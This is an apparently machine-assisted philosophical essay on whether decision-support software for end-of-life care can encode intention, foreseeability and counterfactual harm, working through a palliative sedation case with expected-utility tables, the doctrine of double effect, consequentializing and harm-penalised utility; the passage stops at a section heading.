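# Whether moral theories that weigh intention and outcomes can be encoded in decision-support systems

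## Intention, foresight and outcomes, and what a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is a program that informs, recommends or checks a decision that a person makes. Doctors use such programs to reach a diagnosis or to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment. Many of these decisions are moral as well as medical, so people in medicine, philosophy and computer science have asked which moral considerations a program can handle. Encoding a consideration means stating it in a form that a program can take as input and use in computing its output. Outcomes are the easiest to encode, because a programmer can list them and assign them probabilities. But many moral theories also judge an act by what the agent meant to do, what the agent could foresee, and what would have happened otherwise, and it is much less clear that a program can work with those.

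### A dying patient and three options

A woman with advanced cancer has about ten days to live. She is in severe pain, and the usual drugs no longer control it. She is clear-headed and asks for relief. Her doctor can do one of three things:

- continue present care, in which case the pain goes on;
- sedate her, starting with a low dose and raising it only until she is comfortable (doctors call this titration), with a small chance that the drug suppresses her breathing and she dies within a day;
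- inject a lethal dose, which ends the pain by ending her life.

| Option | Possible outcome | Probability | Value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present care | Lives ten days in pain | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Titrated sedation | Lives ten days, pain relieved | 0.95 | 80 | 78 (both outcomes together) |
| Titrated sedation | Dies within a day, pain relieved | 0.05 | 40 | |
| Lethal dose | Dies within a day, pain ended | 1.00 | 40 | 40 |

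Each outcome has a value from 0 to 100 for how good it is for her. Relief under sedation gets 80 rather than 100 because she spends much of her remaining time drowsy. The probabilities and values are all invented for illustration.

The 5% in this case is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, not a medical estimate, and it has to be above zero because otherwise sedation would carry no risk of death to argue about. Cochrane's 2015 review, *Sedation medication for relieving symptoms at the end of life*, covers 14 studies with 4,167 adults, of whom 1,137 received sedation. Thirteen of the studies measured survival, and none found a statistically significant difference between sedated and unsedated patients. This is some evidence that the true figure is close to zero, but not strong evidence, because no study was randomised and doctors presumably sedate different patients from the ones they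 leave awake. Newer work has not solved this problem. *Propofol for palliative sedation* (Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina, 2026) reviews ten studies of one fast-acting anaesthetic and rates the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. Sedated patients do sometimes have trouble breathing. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation?* describes a study that recorded pauses in breathing in one of 32 patients under proportional sedation and in four of 18 under deep sedation, though the study's investigators judged no death probably or definitely related to the drugs. *Neue Empfehlungen zur palliativen Sedierung* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024), a German summary of current recommendations, states that doctors cannot completely exclude a small risk of shortening an individual patient's life.

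Philosophers more often use morphine in this example. One doctor injects a large dose to kill the patient, and another injects the same dose to relieve pain, expecting that it will hasten death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes that pair but calls its medical premise a myth, because carefully titrated opioids rarely depress breathing, and warns that the belief may lead doctors to undertreat pain. Sedation is the better example, and it is not rare. *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation* (Surges, Brunsch and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it precedes 10% to 18% of deaths among palliative-care patients in Europe.

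### Expected utility

Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For sedation, that gives 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 78. Present care and the lethal dose have one outcome each, so they score 20 and 40. A program that picks the highest score recommends sedation.

The most disputable number in the table is the 40 for an early death, but the recommendation hardly depends on it. If that value is *x*, sedation scores 76 + 0.05*x*, which beats the lethal dose as long as *x* is below 80 and beats present care as long as *x* is above −1,120. The order of the two losing options depends more on *x*. At 40 the lethal dose ranks above present care, but someone who thinks ten painful days are better for her than an early death would set *x* below 20, which reverses the order. This matters if sedation is unavailable, say because nobody on the shift has the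 training to give it. The program would then recommend killing the patient, and that recommendation would depend on the disputed value of 40.

### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable effects

The calculation also leaves out the doctor's reasons. Suppose two doctors give two such patients the same infusion at the same rates, and both stop raising the dose once the patient is comfortable. Both decisions score 78, even if one doctor wants the patient comfortable and the other wants the patient dead and chose sedation because of the 5% risk.

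An *intended effect* is one the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. When the doctor gives the lethal dose to stop the pain, relief is the end and death is the means, so the doctor intends the death, even if reluctantly. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* distinguishes intending an outcome from wanting it: someone can kill deliberately but with great regret, and a doctor who withdraws a burdensome treatment may be glad that this frees a hospital bed without having done it for that reason.

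A *foreseen side effect* is one the agent expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. When the doctor sedates the patient to make her comfortable, the chance of an early death is a foreseen side effect, because the plan would succeed just as well if the drug did not affect her breathing.

A *foreseeable effect* is one a reasonable person in the agent's position would have expected, whether or not the agent did. Suppose the patient's chart mentions a breathing disorder that raises her risk under sedation from 5% to 30% (again an invented figure), but the doctor does not read it. The doctor foresees a 5% risk, but a 30% risk was foreseeable. Sedation still has the highest expected value, at 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 = 68, though a careful doctor would probably monitor her more closely or discuss the risk with her again.

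Sedation also lowers the patient's consciousness, and whether this effect is intended or merely foreseen depends on the doctor's plan, not on the drug. In *The last low whispers revisited*, Lee (2026) distinguishes sedation that deliberately lowers consciousness, just far enough to make suffering bearable, from treatment that targets the symptoms and lowers consciousness only as a by-product. The ethicist Daniel Sulmasy, whom Lee is answering, accepts the by-product but rejects the deliberate kind in nearly all cases, because he holds that consciousness is a basic human good and a doctor should not intend its loss for the rest of the patient's life. Lee replies that surgeons also intend a harm when they amputate infected limbs, and that the patient's overall benefit can justify it. In the case above, the doctor lowers consciousness as a means to relief, so the effect is intended. Lee and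 Sulmasy disagree about whether it is also a harm of the kind a doctor may not intend.

Clinical guidance relies on the same vocabulary. Surges and colleagues separate palliative sedation from killing on request in four respects: the aim (relief, not death), the means (lowering consciousness as far as relief requires, not a lethal dose), the result (a shortened life is an exceptional side effect, not the definition of success) and the timing (doctors reserve continuous deep sedation for the last phase of life). These are not equally easy to encode, because doses and times appear in the patient's record but the aim appears only if somebody writes it down. In *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010) argued that an earlier version of the European framework had not shown why the difference from "slow euthanasia"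 matters, partly because it overlooked an ambiguity in the concept of intention. Doctors may also lack the single aim that the case assumes. *Goods, causes and intentions* draws on interviews and surveys to argue that many physicians who give sedation have several intentions at once, and that these sometimes include, at least in part, the patient's death.

### What may be done, and who deserves blame

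An act is permissible if someone may do it, and a person is blameworthy to the extent that they deserve blame for an outcome. Impermissibility and blame often go together, but in versions of the sedation case either can occur without the other. The doctor who sedates for the sake of the 5% gives the same treatment at the same dose as a good doctor would, but for a bad reason. One natural verdict is that the treatment was permissible and the doctor is at fault. Suppose instead that the pharmacy mislabels a syringe and a conscientious doctor injects ten times the intended dose. That injection is impermissible, but the doctor deserves little or no blame for it.

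Philosophers disagree about whether a person's intention affects the permissibility of an act or only how we should judge the person. A designer has to take a position on this, because a program that advises on treatment has to identify what the doctor is permitted to do, while one that helps investigate a death may have to assess what the doctor deserves.

### Three families of moral theory

Moral theories require different information about a case. A consequentialist theory requires the outcomes, with their probabilities and values, so the table is nearly all it needs. A deontological theory requires the act and the duties or prohibitions that apply to it, and may forbid the lethal dose whatever the table contains. One of its best-known principles, the doctrine of double effect, holds that an agent who may not cause a harm as a means may sometimes cause it as a proportionate side effect.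 A virtue theory requires the agent's character and motives, so it can be used to assess the doctor who hopes for the 5%. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* (Lozano, 2026) matches virtue, deontological and consequentialist theories to the actor, the deed and the consequences respectively, and cites experiments in which all three made a stable contribution to people's moral judgements. Lozano adds that this finding concerns how people judge and leaves open how they should.

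With the invented numbers, adherents of all three could endorse sedation, for different reasons. They disagree when sedation is unavailable, or when someone asks about the doctor instead of the treatment.

### Counterfactual outcomes and structural causal models

If a drug *hastened* a patient's death, the patient would have lived longer without it. That longer life is a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to the same patient if the doctor had chosen differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form of counterfactual claims as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred".

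A structural causal model is a way to compute counterfactual outcomes. It consists of a set of variables and equations saying how each depends on the others. For the sedation case a small one will do:

```
treatment ---------------> pain relief ---> value of outcome
treatment ---------------> early death ---> value of outcome
sensitivity to the drug -> early death
```

In the equations, pain relief occurs if the treatment is sedation or the lethal dose. Early death occurs if the treatment is the lethal dose, or if it is sedation and the patient is sensitive to the drug. Five patients in a hundred are sensitive, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The table gives the value of the outcome.

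Before treatment, the model gives the same forecast as the table, a 5% probability of early death if the patient is sedated. Suppose the doctor sedated her and she died within a day. Unlike the table, the model can then be used to calculate what would have happened if her present care had continued. The calculation has three steps.

1. Use what happened to work out the background facts. She died early under sedation, so she must have been sensitive to the drug.
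2. Change the treatment to present care and keep everything else about her fixed, including the sensitivity.
3. Run the equations again. There is no early death and no pain relief.

Under present care, this woman would have lived about ten days in pain, and sedation shortened her life by about nine days. Whether sedation harmed her is less obvious, because on the invented values her actual outcome scores 40 and the alternative scores 20. She did better by the overall measure even though she lived fewer days.

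The first step worked cleanly only because the model contains a single route from sedation to an early death. Real cases can be more complicated. Surges and colleagues describe an 81-year-old woman with metastatic breast cancer and an estimated six months to live, who had decided to stop eating and drinking and asked for sedation. Her team started midazolam, a sedative, at 1 mg an hour and reached sufficient comfort at 2.5 mg. They paused it after 24 hours and resumed it at her request, and she died two days later. Her chart lists every dose, but nobody can tell from it how long she would have lived without the sedation, given that she had stopped drinking. To model her death, somebody would have to supply an equation for that.

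Several sufficient causes can also act at once. Andreas and Guenther (2022) use the example of a neuron that fires if either of two others fires. If both fire, the equation implies that silencing both would have kept the neuron silent, but silencing only one would not. Neither input therefore passes the simple test of "without this, it would not have happened". Similarly, a drug and a disease could each be enough to cause a death. Such cases are one reason why Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, built a more elaborate definition of an actual cause using structural equations.

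### Three jobs for a decision-support system

Lozano adopts the philosopher Adela Cortina's distinction between using a program to aid a decision and delegating the decision to it. A decision-support system, as the term is used here, only aids decisions, but it can do quite different jobs, and the information available to it varies with the job.

*Recommending an option* means comparing the three options and putting one forward before the doctor has decided. There may be no intention to evaluate yet, because the doctor has not formed a plan. But the people who built or bought the program already have purposes, and these can matter too. Lozano, discussing a tool that predicts which patients would survive intensive care, argues that patients could reasonably worry if a hospital adopted it mainly to save money, and that the hospital would have a better justification if it wanted to spare them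 useless treatment.

*Checking a proposed plan* is possible once the doctor has written one. The plan names a drug, a starting dose, a condition for raising the dose and perhaps a purpose, so it gives the program some information about means and ends. The program could compare the plan with current guidance, such as that of Surges and colleagues, who recommend the lowest dose that relieves the suffering, and deep sedation only if light sedation has failed or clearly will not work in time. It could then flag a plan that keeps raising the dose after the patient is comfortable. The flag would be a good reason to ask what the extra drug is for, though it would not prove that the doctor means to kill the patient.

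*Reviewing a past decision* happens after the outcome is known. The program needs the counterfactual outcome and must separate what the doctor could have known then from what everyone knows now. Even if the patient is among the unlucky 5%, the decision to sedate her had an expected utility of 78 when the doctor made it. Blameworthiness is also most likely to come up in a review.

### Three strengths of encoding

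People who say that a program can, or cannot, encode intention may have very different achievements in mind.

The weakest sense of encoding is *representing* a consideration. The program has a field for it and passes on the entry, such as "chance of earlier death, 5%; stated purpose, relief of pain". Representing intention takes only a text box, although what the doctor types may not be what the doctor intends. If the program only stores the entry, it has not encoded anything in the full sense, because its output is the same whatever the entry is.

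*Applying a rule* to the consideration is stronger. The program might warn the doctor whenever a plan lists the patient's death as a step towards relief. This requires a structured plan that marks means and ends, and a rule precise enough to execute. The program does not have to determine whether the plan is acceptable all things considered, and the doctor can respond to the warning.

*Issuing an overall verdict* is the strongest function. The program classifies sedation as permissible and the lethal dose as impermissible, or it ranks all three options. It therefore needs a method for weighing the considerations against each other, including in cases where the highest-scoring available option breaks a rule, as the lethal dose would on the shift where nobody can sedate.

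The difference affects how doctors think as well as what programmers can build. Lozano reports a literature review by Franziska Poszler and Benjamin Lange, who contrast systems that guide a user through an ethical decision with systems that steer the user towards a predetermined result. They conclude that steering discourages users from deliberating and supports their autonomy less. A program that represents considerations is closer to a guiding system, and one that issues verdicts is closer to a steering system. The three strengths are also independent of the three jobs. For example, a program can issue a verdict on a doctor a month after the patient's funeral, or merely display the 5% before a decision.

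## The view that only foreseeable outcomes need encoding

The simplest program for the sedation case would score each option by its expected utility, regardless of what the doctor is trying to achieve. Its defenders can accept that intentions matter when someone judges a doctor and still hold that the program does not need them to compare treatments.

The best argument for this position appeals to the patient's interests. Suppose the only doctor on the shift privately hopes a patient will die, but will give her exactly the infusion that a good doctor would give. If the program withheld its recommendation because of that hope, the patient would spend ten days in pain for someone else's fault. She might reasonably want another doctor to give the infusion, but that is no reason to change the treatment.

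Bad intentions are also dangerous mostly because of what they lead to. A doctor who wants a patient dead is more likely to keep raising the dose after the patient is comfortable. A program can count this as a higher probability of early death, and so use the intention as evidence about outcomes without a separate rule about intentions. A hospital can also compare predicted risks with what later happens to its patients, but it has no comparable way to check a stated purpose. A doctor who learns which purposes trigger an objection can type in a different one.

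### Jackson's three drugs

"Outcomes" could mean the outcomes that will in fact occur or the ones that the evidence makes likely. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) gives the standard statement of objective consequentialism, that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences. The best-known objection is a case the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A physician, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which.

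*The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) reproduces numbers that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman assigned to a version of the case. The table lists them under Jackson's labels, on the assumption that B is in fact the cure.

| Choice | Possible outcomes | Expected utility | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
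| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

If rightness depends on actual outcomes, prescribing drug A is wrong, and Jill knows this in advance because one of the other two drugs is certain to do better. Yet A is clearly the drug to prescribe. On these values, the gamble is worth taking only if Jill is more than 93% sure which drug is the cure (50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) exceeds 40 only when *p* is above 14/15).

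Mason reports that Fred Feldman disagreed, insisting in a 1986 discussion of a case with the same structure that the right drug is the one that would actually be best. She also points out that people use "right" in both ways. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures, she can naturally say that B would have been the right thing to prescribe. The dispute makes little practical difference to a program that gives advice, though, because Jill cannot follow the instruction "Prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure." Actual outcomes become useful afterwards, when the discovery about blood type can improve the probability estimates for the next patient.

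Smith objects that a doctor can lack the probabilities too. In her example, a doctor named Harry can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. Without treatment, the patient might lose the use of her right foot; with treatment, she might lose the use of her left hand or her right hand. Harry has no idea how likely any of these outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that leaving the patient untreated does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still leave her untreated, because the worst possible outcome would then score −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the treatments. Harry therefore chooses something he knows to be wrong by the standard of expected value, just as Jill chooses something she knows to be wrong by the standard of actual value. Smith concludes that Jill's case cannot establish expected value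 as the only standard of obligation, not that doctors should always minimise the worst possible loss.

That seems correct, and it affects how a program should be designed. In Smith's example, the colleague could have had figures that put no treatment at −24 and the first treatment at 7, and Harry could have used them to make the comparison himself. A program that displays only its preferred option leaves the doctor in much the same position as Harry. It would do better to display the probabilities, and it needs another rule for cases where nobody has any.

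### Whose probabilities

In an expected-utility program, an effect is foreseeable to the extent that the available evidence gives it a probability, which raises the question of whose evidence counts. The three original options in the sedation case don't test this well, because on the invented values sedation has the highest expected value at every probability of early death short of certainty. Suppose the doctor could also give lighter sedation, which leaves some pain, adds no risk of early death and has a value of 70. The patient's chart mentions the breathing disorder, but the doctor has not read it.

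| Source of the probability | Chance of early death, standard titration | Expected utility, standard titration | Expected utility, lighter sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who skipped the chart | 5% | 78 | 70 |
| A competent doctor, who read it | 30% | 68 | 70 |
| The program, from records of similar patients | 15% | 74 | 70 |

The recommendation changes at 25%, so the competent doctor's estimate favours lighter sedation and the other two favour the standard kind.

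Using the doctor's own probabilities has a serious philosophical defence. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, argues that obligations depend on what the agent believes. He imagines a doctor who gives a patient a drug that she believes, in line with her evidence, is low-risk and almost sure to work, but the drug kills the patient. Few people would say that she violated an obligation. But her beliefs match her evidence, so the example does not favour belief over evidence. Spelman also accepts some very unattractive results when belief and evidence differ, including that Hitler's command of genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was best. A decision-support system that took its probabilities from the doctor would only do calculations with them, and could never correct a doctor who had missed something in the chart.

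Mason prefers the standard of a reasonable agent, someone good enough at estimating probabilities but not perfectly rational. She applies it to beliefs and values as well as probabilities, since an agent can be mistaken about any of them. It is the natural standard for reviewing a past decision, because reviewers who use it expect of the doctor only what a doctor could have managed.

For advice given beforehand, the best available estimate seems preferable, whatever its source. In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) describes a doctor whose evidence misleads her, despite careful thought, into concluding that treatment A will cure and treatment B will kill. If a program had a test result she had not seen, nobody would want it to reason from her evidence alone. But the program's estimate still has to be good. Its 15% might be lower than the competent doctor's 30%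 because it draws on thousands of patients, or because few of those patients had this disorder.

### Negligence

Negligence law distinguishes what someone foresaw from what they should have foreseen. A doctor who never considered a risk can still be negligent if a competent doctor would have considered it. In *Bolam* (1957), an English court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did.

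The 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* comes even closer to the expected-utility view. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. In the sedation case, the precaution is lighter sedation, which reduces comfort by 10 points (from 80 to 70), while an early death would lose 40 (80 less 40). At the competent doctor's 30%, the expected loss is 0.30 × 40 = 12, so omitting the precaution would be negligent by Hand's formula. At 5%, the expected loss is only 2, so it would not be. The result changes at 25% under both Hand's formula and expected utility, because the two are the same comparison with the terms rearranged.

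Actual law fits this account less closely than it seems to. Courts mostly judge doctors by professional practice, not by multiplying numbers, and a patient who suffers no injury generally has no negligence claim, however reckless the decision was. The standard for a competent doctor can also change. If hospitals come to rely on a program that displays a 30% risk, a doctor who ignores the display will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

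### Decision trees in medicine

Clinical decision analysis has worked in this way for decades. An analyst draws the options as branches, splits each branch wherever chance intervenes, and writes a probability on every split and a value at every end. With the competent doctor's probability, the tree looks like this:

```
standard titration --+-- comfortable, ten days (0.70) --> 80
                     +-- dies within a day     (0.30) --> 40   average 68
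lighter sedation ------- some pain, ten days   (1.00) --> 70   average 70
present care ----------- severe pain, ten days (1.00) --> 20   average 20
```

The analyst then works from right to left, replacing each chance split with its average, and picks the branch with the highest average. The probabilities usually come from trials or patient records. The values can come from patients, who may be asked what risk of the worst outcome they would accept for a chance of the best. Because these numbers are uncertain, the analyst varies them to find where the recommendation changes. In this example, it changes at a 25% risk.

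Nobody enters an intention into the program, but somebody made a moral or legal decision to leave the lethal dose out of the decision tree before the calculation began. This is probably the most common way for a prohibition to get into an outcome-only program.

Choosing which branches to include is a large problem. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, sets out the procedure in nine steps and argues that Jill could not complete even the first, which is to list her alternatives. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and with doses and combinations her options run into the millions. She also could not list every possible outcome of each option or say what each outcome is worth. Feldman's argument is strong against its target, the claim that expected utility makes utilitarianism practical.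 It is weaker against a hospital program, because the designers can use a shortlist of treatments and stop counting consequences after ten days or five years. People still have to defend the shortlist, the cut-off and the values, even though a computer does the multiplication.

Decision analysis of this sort also defines harm only in the interventionist sense, as lower expected utility under one treatment than another across a group of similar patients. Critics have proved that objectives based only on outcomes can select actions that leave a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. *The Application Matters* (2026) describes a continuing dispute among statisticians about whether treatment choices should penalise such losses.

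### Rewriting a ban as a value

Someone who thinks that doctors may never kill as a means will object that expected utility leaves the ban out. A defender of the outcomes-only view can reply that the ban belongs in the values assigned to outcomes, a move philosophers call *consequentializing*. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007) argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be rewritten this way without changing its verdicts. Portmore's 2011 version, quoted in *Going Algorithmic*, covers any "remotely plausible" theory. These qualifiers allow a defender to dismiss as implausible a theory that resists such rewriting.

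This view appeals to engineers because software for maximising a function already exists. Some philosophers also want to use existing methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how Seth Lazar rewrites his own deontological theory to apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information. He does not claim that the rewritten version explains why anything is wrong.

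A ban on killing as a means would take four steps to rewrite.

1. Widen the outcome. It now includes everything that would be true if the doctor acted, including the act itself and its motive. "Dies within a day, pain ended" becomes "dies within a day, pain ended, her doctor having killed her in order to end it".
2. Attach a penalty to that description, say 1,000 points. The lethal dose falls from 40 to −960. Sedation keeps its 78, because a death under sedation is not a means to anything. On the shift where nobody can sedate, the program now recommends present care, and any penalty above 20 would have been enough for that.
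3. Decide how absolute the ban is. Saving twenty other patients, at 80 points each, would outweigh a penalty of 1,000. To prevent this, the program could compare options on forbidden killings first and use everything else only to break ties. Then tiny probabilities take over. If the program thought that one infusion in a million concealed a plan to kill, it would always prefer to leave the patient in pain.
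4. Attach the penalty to the right person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. If every killing costs 1,000 points, killing the sixth scores −1,000 and refusing scores −5,000, so the program recommends the killing. The penalty therefore has to apply only to killings by the person receiving the advice. If the ban also forbids killing one person now to avoid killing two later, the penalty has to apply to this particular decision.

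### Which theories resist

*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Portmore and Martin Peterson among those who think every plausible theory can be rewritten in consequentialist form, and Brown among those who deny that every theory can. Brown bases his argument on a model in which a moral theory takes an agent and a finite set of possible outcomes and marks some of them as right. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes on which the right ones are always the top-ranked ones available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

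*Agent neutrality* requires the same verdicts for every agent who faces the same set of outcomes. The rewritten ban does not meet this requirement. Suppose that in one possible outcome only Dr Ames kills, and in another only Dr Bell does. The ban requires Ames to choose the second and Bell to choose the first, so no single ranking fits both verdicts. Each agent could be given a separate ranking, but Brown argues that nothing then determines how outcomes for Ames compare with outcomes for Bell. Many different overall rankings would fit the verdicts equally well, and there would no longer be one thing that everybody ought to maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* disputes this and defends an agent-neutral consequentialism that allows such constraints by assessing outcomes first-personally.

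The *No moral dilemmas* condition requires at least one right option in every situation. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids both killing a patient and leaving one in agony. When sedation is unavailable, both remaining options are wrong, but a ranking of finitely many outcomes always has a top, so it makes at least one option right. Dreier responds that theories with dilemmas are implausible. Peterson lets the ranking run in a circle, so that each option ranks below another, but Brown's definition excludes circular rankings.

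*Dominance* requires that if one outcome is right and another wrong when both are available, the second can never become right while the first is still available. Brown gives an example of a theory that violates this condition, on which an option is right if it yields at least 80% of the highest total well-being available. If the available totals are 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the cut-off drops to 80 and both are right. A hospital policy of accepting any treatment that is nearly as good as the best one has the same structure.

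These results limit the claim that every moral theory is really a form of consequentialism, but they are less of an obstacle to programming. A program can look up who is logged in, so it can store a separate ranking for each doctor. Brown objects that these rankings do not add up to a single good, but that need not matter to the program's designers. Dilemmas and "good enough" rules require more than a fixed score for each outcome. A program can still handle them by returning "no permissible option" or computing a cut-off from the whole list, though it then no longer simply maximises. Brown also assumes that each act has one definite outcome, so his proof does not address risk, which is where the absolute ban had difficulty.

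### What the engineer still has to supply

The general recipe for rewriting a theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives. An engineer must already know which acts are permissible to use it. The engineer can then store the theory's verdicts in a form that suits decision software, but cannot use the procedure to derive verdicts that the theory's adherents have not reached.

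To apply the penalty for killing as a means, the program also needs data on whether a death occurred, who caused it, by what act, and whether it was part of the plan or a side effect. A chart of drugs and doses does not show whether the doctor intended the death, so someone would have to enter the plan by hand or find a way to infer it. Rewriting the ban moves the doctor's intention from the rule into the description of the outcome, but the engineer still has to encode it.

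Explanations are also a problem. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that even if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking them is wrong. Likewise, the lethal dose may score −960 because killing is wrong. A doctor who asks why it scored so low needs to be told about the ban on killing, which the score only records.

A defender of the outcome-only view would do better not to rely on consequentializing, because if outcomes include motives, the program still has to handle intention. The view is distinctive only if outcomes are limited to things like pain, wakefulness and days of life.

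### The verdict on sedation

On that narrower reading, the program recommends titrated sedation, at 78. It recommends lighter sedation instead if that is available and the breathing disorder puts the risk at 30%. The doctor's hopes don't affect the recommendation unless there is evidence that they will lead to a larger dose.

The program still recommends the lethal dose when nobody can sedate her. A defender could add further foreseeable effects, such as patients avoiding hospitals where doctors kill, and the recommendation would change if these outweighed the lethal dose's 20-point lead over present care. It would then depend on an estimate of how other patients will react, but most opponents of killing object to it for other reasons. A defender could also accept the result and say that ending her life is better than ten days of severe pain. But she asked for relief, not death, and the program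 can take account of that only if somebody lowers the 40.

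## The view that harm is measured against what would have happened

Expected utility counts a death as the same loss whether the drug or the disease caused it. A doctor who has promised to do no harm may reasonably object, because the promise was about deaths that doctors cause. Some researchers therefore want a program to compare what happened to a patient with what would have happened to that patient without the drug.

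Philosophers call this the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account, though he argues against it. The account explains why a useless treatment does not harm a patient who then dies of cancer, while a treatment that kills a recovering patient does. It also covers losses that leave someone well off, as when a thief takes half of a lottery winner's money, an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). An account that defines harming as causing a bad state would not count that theft as a harm.

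### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover anyway, so survival is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, so survival is again 80%. A program that scores treatments only by survival rate would score the two equally.

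To count the patients each treatment harms, Richens and colleagues build a structural causal model with three hidden traits. Half of all patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The traits are independent of each other, which gives these numbers for every 100 patients:

| What happens, compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
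|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 rescues ten more people from the disease, but it kills ten whom the disease would have spared.

Richens and colleagues claim that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 but cite no evidence. A defender of expected utility can answer that patients have no reason to share this preference. Each has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment, and since nobody can tell who is allergic, a patient choosing for herself could toss a coin. The preference for treatment 1 is easier to defend as a view about what doctors may do to people than about what patients should want.

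The figure of ten also depends on the traits being independent. If the allergy occurred only in people who would have died untreated, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it occurred only in robust people, the treatment would harm 20 in every 100. Survival would be 80% in both cases, so critics doubt that anyone can estimate this kind of harm from survival data.

### Harm, benefit and expected utility

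The general definition compares the utility a patient actually received with the utility she would have received under a default action, such as no treatment. Since nobody can be certain what would have happened, it averages over the possibilities:

```
harm    = average of max(0, utility under default - actual utility)
benefit = average of max(0, actual utility - utility under default)
```

The average weights each counterfactual outcome by its probability, given what the doctor did and what then happened to the patient. The "max" keeps gains in some possibilities from cancelling losses in others. To forecast a treatment's harm, the program averages again over the treatment's possible outcomes.

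By Theorem 1, an action's expected utility minus that of the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This holds because at least one of the benefit and the harm is zero in any single possibility, so benefit minus harm is the difference in utility, and the average of these differences equals the difference between the average utilities. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.30 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.40 and an expected harm of 0.10. Benefit minus harm is 0.30 for both, which matches the rise in survival from 50% without treatment to 80% with either one.

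It follows that a program maximising expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this exchange rate with the *harm-penalised utility*:

```
harm-penalised utility = utility - λ × harm
```

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the program penalises harm. At zero, the program maximises ordinary expected utility. At a positive λ, it chooses an option with one more unit of harm only if that option also brings at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.80 at every weight and treatment 2 scores 0.80 − 0.10λ, so the program chooses treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

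The choice of λ matters much more if treatment 1 is unavailable. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.50, and treatment 2 beats that only while λ is below 3. With a larger weight, the program would leave everyone untreated. This would avoid killing ten people in every 100, but 30 more would die overall. Some people would accept that because they believe a doctor must not kill, but most patients with the disease would presumably want the treatment. Letting more people die to avoid causing deaths needs a much stronger justification than using a harm penalty to break ties between equally effective treatments.

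The penalty also changes the choice between standard titration and lighter sedation for the woman with cancer. Suppose lighter sedation, valued at 70, is the default. At a 5% risk of early death, standard titration leaves 95% of patients better off by 10 and the rest worse off by 30, for an expected benefit of 9.5 and an expected harm of 1.5. Standard titration scores higher until λ reaches about 5.3. Under expected utility, the choice switched to lighter sedation at a risk of 25%, and a λ of 1 lowers that threshold to about 14%. Lighter sedation would then score higher at the 15% risk estimated from records of similar patients.

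### What the theorems prove about outcome-only scores

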